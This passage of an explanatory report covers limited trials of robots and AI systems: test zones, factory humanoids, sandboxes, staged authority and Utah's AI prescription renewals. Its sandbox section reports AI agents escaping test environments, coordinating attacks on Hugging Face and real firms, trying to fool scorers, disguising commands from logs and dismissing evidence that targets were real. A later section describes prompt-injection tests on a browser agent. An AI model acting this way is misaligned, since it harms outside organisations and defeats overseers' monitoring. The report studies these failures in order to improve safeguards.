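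### Japan's test zones and Toyota's town

Japan has often isolated robots by designating areas for testing them. It opened its first special zone for robots in Fukuoka in 2003, and researchers from Waseda University tested two-legged robots on public roads there from 2004 to 2007. These zones mainly make it easier to get permission for tests. They don't necessarily keep the public out, so operators have to protect passers-by in other ways.

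In the Hamadori area of Fukushima, operators can choose how much isolation they want. They can fly a drone inside the net, use the runway with its buffer zone, or take off from a second runway about 13 kilometres away and fly straight out over the sea. Fukushima Robot Test Field's *The Home of Cutting-Edge Robot Development* reports 912 demonstrations in the Hamadori zone by the end of October 2022. That is a lot of use, but the count doesn't measure safety, since one demonstration might last ten minutes and another a month.

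Some robots have since left the zones. The Star's *Japan rolls out 'humble and lovable' delivery robots* (2023) reported that a revised traffic law allowed delivery robots on streets throughout Japan from April 2023. Evertiq's *Tokyo wants to build a city-sized testbed for humanoid robots* (2026) describes plans for a much larger test area, involving around 70 companies and organisations, including SoftBank and Hitachi. Distance can't provide much protection in a district with restaurants and visitors, so the robots themselves will have to be safe around people.

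Toyota's Woven City, a small town in Shizuoka Prefecture where companies try out products on residents, is isolated mainly through its choice of residents. The first, Toyota Group employees and their families, moved in from September 2025, and Toyota (2025) expected the first phase to house about 300 people. According to Woven by Toyota, the subsidiary that runs the project, the town opened a development centre in part of a former car plant in April 2026, with indoor testing areas where companies can try prototypes before residents encounter them. In August 2026 Woven City invited applications from people already registered as living in the prefecture.

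Choosing residents lets the organisers inform everyone in advance and collect detailed complaints. But Toyota employees are probably more familiar with the technology than most people, and some may hesitate to criticise their employer's projects. Opening the town to other local people reduces both problems, although people who apply to live in a test town are likely to be unusually interested in new technology. The site also accepts visitors, who need protection too but have had much less time to learn how the robots behave.

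### Humanoid robots in factories

A factory is a convenient place to try humanoid robots because it excludes the public and its managers can train everyone inside. These robots have arms and legs and are meant to use equipment designed for people. Mercedes-Benz has been testing one called Apollo, made by the US company Apptronik, at its Berlin-Marienfelde site. According to WardsAuto, Apollo's tasks include carrying components and helping workers on the production line.

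The robots' skills vary widely from task to task. In tests of Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 model in summer 2026, the Apollo robot picked objects up from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts but from the floor in only 45.7%, as Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports. With a more dexterous hand, it succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Google DeepMind acknowledges that handling objects with several fingers is still difficult.

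These figures come from the company and measure finished work, not safety. A dropped part may be harmless, and a robot that packs every part correctly could still knock over a worker. To judge whether people can work beside the robot, the factory also needs to record falls, unexpected movements, contacts with staff and how often someone has to step in.

### What isolation removes from the test

The sites differ in what protects people, and also in what the machines never meet.

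| Trial | Main protection | What the site removed or reduced |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A | A person able to take over, plus an independent fallback | Unplanned encounters with other aircraft |
| Mine trucks | Place, with controlled entrances and separate areas | Children, crowds and ordinary road traffic |
| Fukushima test field | Place, with a net for some flights | Bystanders and buildings close to the flight path |
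| Woven City | Place and selected residents | Most strangers |
| Factory humanoids | Place, with trained staff | Children, customers and untrained users |

Mines control who enters, so a mine truck would not meet someone like the woman in a wheelchair who chased a duck in front of Google's car. It also doesn't have to predict whether a child will follow a ball into the road or whether a cyclist has seen it. Even so, an unmarked intersection led to a collision between a truck and a water cart at one mine. A truck that performs well at a mine may therefore not perform as well on a city street.

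Developers can reintroduce some of what they removed, in a controlled form. The Air Force replaced simulated opponents with a real aircraft once it had some experience, and a robot company could send trained staff or padded dummies across its machine's path. Such tests can reproduce only the behaviour that somebody thinks to include, so later trials still have to involve ordinary people, which for a factory robot usually means removing the fence.

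### Before the fence comes down

Installers bolt a conventional industrial robot to the floor, so they know how far it can reach and can put a fence just beyond that. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, allows people to share the space if the installer assesses the risks of the particular task and replaces the fence with other protection. The robot can halt when someone enters its area, keep a safe distance from them, or limit the force of any contact.

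The safe distance between a person and a robot depends on how fast each is moving and how quickly the robot can stop. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres a second while its arm moves towards them at 1 metre a second. The sensors need 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm needs another 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. In that half-second the person covers 0.8 metres and the arm covers 0.3 metres, so the robot must begin to react when they are at least 1.1 metres apart. The installer then adds a margin for sensor errors. If a heavier load makes the arm slower to stop, the required distance increases.

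If contact is acceptable, the installer must keep its force and pressure below limits that vary by body part. According to the website Humanoid Liability, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 absorbed ISO/TS 15066, the separate document that these limits came from. That edition also replaced the word "cobot" with "collaborative applications". The change makes sense because the same arm might be safe handing over a sponge but dangerous handing over a knife.

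Humanoids complicate this because they walk and have to balance. BSI, the British standards body, found that ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of mobility, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that actively balance, and that the standard for service robots, ISO 13482, does not cover factories. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap, but ISO lists it as a committee draft. *prEN ISO 25785-1*, the entry from the German standards body DIN, lists exclusions such as freezers, underground sites and handling molten metal.

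A stop button that cuts the power makes most fixed arms safe, but it can make a humanoid robot fall over. A robot 1.7 metres tall could hit someone about that far away as it falls, or further away if its arm is stretched out. Its makers therefore need a way for it to sit or kneel under control that works even when the main software has failed.

Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work on the new standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests publication around mid-2028. Until then, a factory that wants a humanoid to work without a fence has to combine the existing standards with its own assessment of how the robot walks, carries things and falls.

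## Isolated computing environments for software systems

How far an AI agent can reach depends on which other computers it can contact, so isolating it mostly means controlling its connections. Developers do this with a sandbox, a closed computing environment where an agent can run commands and make mistakes without affecting anything outside. In 2026, during laboratory tests that were supposed to be harmless, some agents got out of a sandbox through a software flaw, others used connections that people had left open, and both groups acted against real organisations.

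### How a sandbox works

Engineers testing an agent that repairs code first give it a separate computer, usually a virtual machine, which is a program that imitates a complete computer. They can delete the virtual machine after each run and start again from a clean copy. A container is a lighter alternative that starts faster, but it shares the core of the operating system with other programs on the machine, and a flaw in that core can expose them all.

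The engineers then block all network traffic except what the task needs. They usually have to permit one connection, because the model runs on its developer's servers and must receive results from the sandbox and send back the next command. They keep passwords and access keys outside the sandbox. If the agent has to read a database, a separate program can add the password to each request on its way out, so the agent never holds a password it could use elsewhere.

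The sandbox also keeps a log of every command and connection, which the engineers store where the agent can't edit it. A monitor checks the agent's actions against the rules of the trial. The monitor may be a fixed rule, such as ending the run at any contact with an unfamiliar address, or a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions and written reasoning. A live monitor checks each action before it takes effect and can halt the run, while an offline monitor checks the log afterwards, when it can help engineers find harm but not prevent it.

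Every permitted connection is a possible way out of a sandbox. An agent that repairs code often needs software packages from the internet. Engineers can provide them through an internal service that downloads the packages and keeps copies. The agent then has no internet access itself, but the service does, and a flaw in the service may let the agent reach further than intended. A shared service also links sandboxes that should be separate, since an agent in one may find traces left by an agent in another. Loading the packages beforehand and closing the connection would avoid both problems, but then the agent couldn't fetch a package that nobody had thought to include.

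### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, which measures how well they can find and exploit security flaws. To measure their maximum capability, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the filters that block dangerous activity by customers. That left the isolated environment as the main protection. It had no direct internet connection, only an internal package service, in which the models found a previously unknown flaw.

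Hugging Face had noticed the break-in first. It announced the week before that an AI agent system was responsible, without knowing whose, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found evidence that their own agents were involved.

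In a technical report published in August, OpenAI described several earlier warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes through the package service, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

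On 4 July the agents overloaded the service and it went down. The next day staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and started a rebuilt version. However, the incident managers did not understand the significance of the messages between agents. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, found another flaw, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

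Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible came from later runs. The decision to resume on 7 July probably mattered more. By then staff had repaired the flaws they knew about but had not addressed why agents kept looking for new ones. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Part of the reason was that many of the tasks may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was nearly fifty times as likely to be discussed as any other. The agents also had far more time to think than OpenAI's customers can buy, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join in.

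*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the answers online. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Either way, the agents were trying to cheat, and OpenAI had given them tasks that may have been impossible to pass without cheating. OpenAI's staff knew that an agent might try to escape, but hundreds of agents organising a joint attack through a package service is closer to an unknown risk.

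### A connection left open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models did not have to break out of the test environment, because it had a live internet connection, the result of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built it. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

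In four of the runs, a model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published harmful software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. A third model attacked an unrelated company but stopped after concluding that the target was real. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed anything.

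Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read a thousand transcripts at random would have had only a 4% chance of finding one. All six took place in one partner's environment, and a simple test of whether its machines could reach an outside address could have revealed the problem before the first run.

In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had overlooked. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept the run going. The model tried to stop seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into systems that belonged to someone else. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

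The company also revised its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, largely because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had explained away considerable evidence that their surroundings were real, and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote.

### Access granted on purpose

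The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. According to its *Incident Report* of 4 August, AISI gave agents in one cybersecurity test open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, but a human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

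On 28 July a security alert flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and AISI shut down every run within an hour. The behaviour had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitor for the test itself. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models, and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

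On 9 October Anthropic reported more unintended actions by its models, on live websites and outside its cybersecurity tests. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes models that submitted real government forms and used a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. While working through example tasks on random web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic did not discover the submission until ten weeks later. Anthropic considers the overall harm minimal.

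### Four causes

| Case | How the agents reached real systems | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Unknown flaws in a permitted service, after missed warnings | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic and Irregular, from January | Connection left open by mistake | Anthropic, in a search months later |
| AISI, July | Internet access granted on purpose | AISI's general security monitoring |
| Anthropic, live websites | Internet access granted on purpose | Anthropic, in a later review |

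These causes need different remedies. Engineers can find an open connection by testing for it, but they can't test for a flaw nobody knows about, so they need a second barrier behind the first. When an organisation deliberately grants access, the sandbox is working as designed, and the organisation has to reconsider that access each time it tests a more capable model. An ignored warning is a failure of authority or judgement. Van de Poel asks that organisers be able and willing to stop an experiment. OpenAI's staff were able to stop the run on 27 June but did not think they needed to.

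In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Extra layers can help a great deal. If two barriers each fail independently in one run in a thousand, both will fail in only one run in a million. Real barriers are seldom fully independent, because two that use the same software share its flaws, and an agent that gets past one may learn something useful about the other.

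### Pauses and repairs

All three organisations stopped some of their work. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack. AISI ended its related tests and withdrew internal access to the most capable models. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. By 31 August it had restarted the tests and most of the training under new rules. In October it cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations.

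Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow the same practices as its own staff. By default, the sandbox has no connection except the one to the model, and the tester confirms this before every evaluation. Before the evaluation, the tester also has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. A person supervises closely, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. Anthropic recommends a long escape trial because some evaluations involve thousands of runs, and an agent may eventually find a gap that it missed in earlier runs.

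The tester must also confirm that each task has a solution and state which targets and actions are within bounds. Anthropic wants these boundaries phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection working by mistake, a model given the description may conclude that the internet is simulated, whereas the instruction still applies. A live monitor reads the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run and alerts a person if the model goes out of bounds. Anthropic is preparing similar practices for the selected customers who use Claude Mythos 5 without cybersecurity safeguards.

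OpenAI has made larger changes to its network. Risky code must now run in virtual machines behind two separate sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one around the wider group of computers. A new monitor checks models' written reasoning and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Under this rule, the people on call on 27 June would have had to show that it was safe to continue. OpenAI is also building a way to end a run automatically if nobody responds. AISI will require testers to justify internet access in each case and is adding live monitoring.

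### Evidence that the repairs work

Most of the evidence comes from replaying past incidents. Anthropic replayed the moments when Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking the real company to test whether clearer boundaries help. In unchanged replays, the model continued to interact with the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed the company was a real, long-established business barely changed this rate. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced it to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

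This supports the advice on stating boundaries, but other models may respond differently. Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack despite stronger hints that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside their task. Making tasks solvable does not always prevent misbehaviour either. In some of AISI's runs, agents misbehaved even though they had the information they needed to solve the task properly.

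Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, but engineers had built them with those incidents in mind. An older offline monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the claim in the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. But the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model had not written about the harm it was causing. Developers would benefit from running one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that doesn't.

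OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Such a monitor is easier to design after the event. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. An alert from the new monitor would have helped only if staff had acted on it, so the new rule on pausing may be as important as the monitor.

After the October incidents, Anthropic tested its blocking tools on the reported cases, and the tools stopped all of them, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. The company is still restricting live internet access until it can establish that its safeguards are reliable. This precaution is sensible because a tool that blocks every known case may still miss a new kind.

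Newer models may attempt fewer harmful actions that a sandbox has to contain. In a simulated version of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were fake, which was true. It is therefore hard to tell how they would behave on the real internet, and a rate near one in three is still far too high to run them without a sandbox.

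Outside reviewers have so far examined the models more than the repairs. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The review excluded OpenAI's planned repairs and did not check its technical report. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors use. An outside team should resolve the discrepancy, since every monitor depends on an accurate log.

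METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and a wide range of transcripts. Two other METR reviews of Anthropic are not substitutes for this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. METR's November report is about how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research and is separate from its work on the incidents (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). An outside team could test the repairs directly by trying to get an agent out of the rebuilt sandboxes, and by raising a false alarm at night to see whether anyone stops the run.

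## Limits on what the system may do during a trial

A sandbox limits what a system can reach, but a limited trial has to let it reach something real, such as a customer's money or a patient's prescription. The developer has to decide how much the system may do without a person's approval.

### Steps of authority

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) ranks four levels of authority: recommending an action, carrying it out after approval, acting alone under a cap, and acting alone without one. Shadow running ranks below all four. A shop that wants an AI agent to handle refunds could move it through these five levels in order, or stop permanently at any of them.

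In shadow running, the agent receives every real refund request and records what it would do, while staff deal with the customer as usual. The shop can compare the two sets of decisions without risking any money, and it sees requests that nobody would have thought to include in a simulation. Shadow running shows the agent's errors but not how staff would respond to its output. They might follow a bad recommendation, ignore a good one, or spend longer on each case. Conversations also break off early, because if the agent requests a photo of a broken kettle, nobody passes the request to the customer. Where staff make a mistake, the agent's correct answer looks like an error because it differs from theirs.

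When the agent gives advice, an employee sees its recommendation and then decides. The shop learns whether the advice changes decisions and saves time. As with any heavy supervision, it doesn't learn how the agent would do alone. It also doesn't learn whether the agent can make a payment correctly, because the employee still makes the payments.

A trial can let the system act only after a person approves each action. For example, a shop's AI agent might prepare a refund and send it once an employee approves. This tests how the agent carries out the refund, and reveals faults such as paying twice or paying the wrong account. But if the employee stops reading carefully, the shop will have false confidence in the agent.

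Under a cap, the agent might pay refunds of up to $50 without asking. The shop can then observe what happens when nobody checks a payment beforehand, how long staff take to notice a mistake, and whether customers learn which stories get them a refund. It can't observe problems specific to large refunds, such as organised fraud with expensive phones. Removing the cap lets the shop observe those too, but its losses are no longer capped. The trial is then still limited only if some other restriction remains, such as a single branch or a short list of customers.

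Under Srivastava's rules, results from a lower level of authority never count as evidence for a higher one. Results from a small number of cases may count as evidence for a larger number if the developer explains why and tests that assumption. His prototype allows at most a six-fold increase, a limit he set as a policy choice, and he demonstrates the framework on invented cases such as refunds and account reconciliation. The rule on authority has a firmer basis than the six-fold limit, because moving up a level weakens or removes the human checks that helped to produce the earlier results.

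### Limits on volume, money and reach

The shop can hold the agent at one level of authority and still make the trial larger or smaller in other ways.

| Limit | Example for a refund agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 40 refunds a day | A rare fault never appears |
| Size of transaction | Nothing over $50 | A fraudster splits one large claim into many small ones |
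| Kind of task | Damaged goods only | The agent mistakes another kind of request for a permitted one |
| Websites and tools | The payment system, but no email | A permitted tool has a use nobody expected |
| Hours of operation | Weekdays, while a supervisor is present | The trial misses customers who write at night |
| Reversible actions only | Store credit instead of bank transfers | The customer spends the credit before anyone notices |

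These limits protect best when combined. If each refund is capped at $50 and the agent can issue only 40 a day, the shop can lose at most $2,000 a day. The $50 cap alone wouldn't limit the total loss, because the agent could issue thousands of refunds.

A limit is also stronger when something outside the model enforces it. Instructions can leave gaps, as they did when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip. A payment system that rejects any payment over $50 works whether or not the agent understands the rule.

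Whether an action is reversible can depend on how soon someone notices it. An office worker can restore a deleted file until the system empties the bin. A patient can stop taking a drug that a program wrongly renewed, but stopping doesn't undo the doses already taken, as the fialuridine patients found.

### From a silent trial to the ward

Hospitals often call shadow running a silent trial, or silent mode. *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials* (Anbil and Khot, 2026) describes a framework by Jacqueline You and colleagues for introducing clinical AI in four phases, modeled on those of drug research. In the first phase, the program runs on past records or in silent mode. In the second, it runs in the background on live data. In the third, it goes into use in several clinical settings and is compared with usual care, and in the fourth it stays under long-term monitoring. The framework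 calls the second phase a test of efficacy, which in medicine means how well a treatment works under ideal conditions. That label overstates what the phase can show. Nobody acts on the program's predictions, so a hospital can measure their accuracy but can only estimate whether using them would help patients.

Checking accuracy can be reason enough to run a silent trial. Researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto built a program that predicts from ultrasound images whether a baby's swollen kidney is obstructed. *The silent trial* (Kwong et al., 2022) reports the program's scores on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The program scored 0.90 in development but 0.50 on new patients in silent mode, so without the silent trial the hospital's doctors would have received worthless advice. The researchers traced the drop to changes in the babies' ages, in which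 kidney was affected and in the format of the images. After corrections, the program scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data.

Another Toronto hospital, St. Michael's, moved a program called CHARTwatch from silent mode to live use. It alerts staff when a patient on a general medical ward seems likely to die or need intensive care. Verma and colleagues (2024) compared about 13,600 admissions from before and after it went live in 2020. Deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%. On wards without the program they fell from 2.1% to 1.9%, which could easily have been chance. A silent trial could not have produced this result, because it depended on what doctors and nurses did after an alert. The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would give. The live period overlapped with the pandemic, and the range of uncertainty around the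 improvement just included no effect.

DECIDE-AI (Vasey et al., 2022) is a guideline for reporting the small live studies that come between a silent trial and a large comparison. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers should report who used the system, how often users followed its output and why they sometimes didn't, what errors occurred, how users' performance changed with practice, and whether anyone changed the software during the study. Most of these concern how people respond to the system, which a silent trial leaves out. The guideline sets no pass marks, so a hospital that follows every item must still decide whether the results are good enough.

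### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began testing a gradual transfer of a doctor's authority to software. The company Doctronic runs a chatbot that renews prescriptions for Utah residents, and state officials waived the rule that only licensed professionals may prescribe. Patients prove their identity, photograph the pill bottle and answer questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. The program checks their prescription against a national pharmacy database.

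The chatbot may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a drug or change a dose. The original list had 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It contained no controlled substances, and the company left out injections as a precaution. Patients must see a clinician after a certain number of renewals. They can also ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist can refer any renewal to one.

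The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets three phases of increasing authority for an AI program that renews prescriptions. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the program sends the renewal and a doctor reviews it afterwards. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes a 10% sample in the second phase. If five of the 1,000 patients received a harmful renewal, a 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time, while a full review would cover them all.

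The trial started at the stage where the system acts after approval. The main evidence in the company's proposal was its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. But diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), argues that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. A shadow run on ordinary renewal requests could have supplied some of that data.

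The state published results for the first five months in May. Of every 100 requests, the program recommended renewing about 72 and referred 28 to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with about 65 of the 72 recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, on the rest. After a second doctor reviewed the rest, about two of the 72 recommendations had the support of neither doctor. The doctors thought the program was right to refer about 19 of the 28 other requests and too cautious in referring nine. The state's AI office welcomed the caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it, as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports.

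State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, adds that reviewers agreed with the program as often as they agreed with each other. That is a sensible standard, since doctors often differ, but the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the program had gathered. Alan Smith, the family doctor who heads the board, worries about patients on blood thinners who develop a stomach ulcer. If the program fails to ask about signs of bleeding, the reviewer may miss the problem too. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, which would be more useful if its doctors questioned some patients themselves.

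About three months into the trial, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the program found possible weaknesses. The state had little firm evidence of benefit because it had put off most measurements of it until later phases.

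In April, 11 of the licensing board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the trial. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) refused on the ground that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. This is a good defence of the first phase, but the board objected mainly to automatic renewal, which comes later. The American College of Physicians raised a related concern, that a refill request can give a doctor a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Agreement rates don't measure the loss of that chance, because they count only decisions about the drug.

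The state tightened the trial by removing two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, and setting a new condition for leaving the first phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Originally, the whole list of drugs could advance after 250 cases, an average of little more than one per drug. Now each group of drugs needs its own 250 reviewed prescriptions and the office's approval, so the system can't gain autonomy over blood thinners based on its results for allergy pills.

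In July 2026 doctors were still reviewing every renewal, although the company told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it expected to move to full automation soon. The agreement's first term ran to October, and the state had to make a new decision for it to continue. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, has said the company can tune the program to approve more of the cases in which it was too cautious. The tuned program would differ slightly from the one the doctors reviewed, so the 91% agreement rate might no longer hold. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher, uses the term "scope creep" for the general problem that once an organisation has accepted a system, the vendor can change it a great deal with less scrutiny than it faced at first.

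Utah has reused the design with different numbers. Since October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has diagnosed acne and prescribed any of eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients beforehand, for the next 400 in weekly batches, and then for at least 10% each month. The app has more authority than Doctronic's because it starts treatment, but a smaller initial batch is defensible when the most likely harm is dry or peeling skin. Nolla also met with the licensing board before the launch, and a doctor the board chose oversees the reviews.

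### A browser agent with a thousand users

In August 2025, Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan a trial Chrome extension that lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms. The best-known risk was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them as if they came from the user.

Before the trial, Anthropic's staff ran 123 tests based on 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. In one attack without safeguards, a fake security email said that messages needed deleting, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. On a separate set of four attacks designed for browsers, such as instructions in invisible form fields, safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

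One attack in nine was still succeeding, so Anthropic also limited what the agent could do. Users granted access site by site. Claude asked for confirmation before publishing content, making a purchase or sharing personal data, and Anthropic blocked whole categories of website, including financial services. The agent thus had two levels of authority, acting alone on routine clicks and only after approval on riskier ones. This suits agents well, because people asked to approve every click would soon do so without looking.

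Anthropic made the extension available to all Max subscribers in November 2025 and to its other paying customers in December. In November it reported that attacks succeeded about 1% of the time against a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with updated safeguards, even when the attacker adapted and tried many times, and it acknowledged that this was still a meaningful risk. The tests had changed, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 11.2%. Both figures come from staged attacks, so they don't show how often users met real ones. The thousand users in the trial could show which sites people visit and which tasks they hand over, but criminals have little reason to write attacks for a product with so few users.

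### Safe but uninformative trials

The main objection to tight limits is that they can keep a trial safe while its organisers learn almost nothing from it. Srivastava gives an example in which 1% of refunds are wrong and each wrong refund costs $200. At 300 refunds a day, the company would lose 300 × 365 × 0.01 × $200, or $219,000, a year. If it is willing to lose $300,000 a year, the trial passes even if its checks catch nothing. At 1,644 refunds a day, the yearly loss would be about $1.2 million, and the trial would have given no evidence that the checks could reduce it.

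The best reply is to make each step test something that the previous one could not. In Utah, the first phase tests whether doctors agree with the program. The second can measure whether patients get their drugs sooner, and how many renewals need correcting after they reach the pharmacy. The third can test whether quality holds up when doctors seldom check the renewals. If organisers can't name anything new that a step would test, they should skip or redesign it, since it would expose people to risk and delay the benefits for no reason.

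A trial's result must also be worth its cost. Srivastava estimates the most a company could gain from knowing for certain whether to expand. For his hypothetical agent, which pays refunds without human approval, this is $88,629, so a $200,000 live trial isn't worth running. A $15,000 shadow run can't show whether the agent saves money, but it might show an error rate low enough to justify a cheaper trial in which staff approve each payment.

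Organisers can also learn more from a small trial by planting difficult cases. If the shop slips 59 fraudulent requests into the queue and its checks stop all of them, the shop can be 95% confident that the checks stop at least 95% of fraud of that kind. If 1% of real requests were fraudulent, it would need about 5,900 requests to see 59 fraudulent ones. The method works only for tricks the shop already knows, so it does little to reveal unknown risks.

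Developers can't answer some questions with a small trial. Criminals attack a browser agent once enough people use it, and fraudsters study a refund agent once it pays out enough to be worth the effort. A developer can't get evidence about such attacks before expanding, but it can expand in stages, keep the confirmations and blocked sites in place as new users arrive, and watch for attacks its staff didn't anticipate.

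## Supervisors: who they are and how well they catch errors

Caps and confirmations keep mistakes in a trial small, but someone still has to notice those mistakes. What supervisors can notice and how fast they must act vary widely by job.

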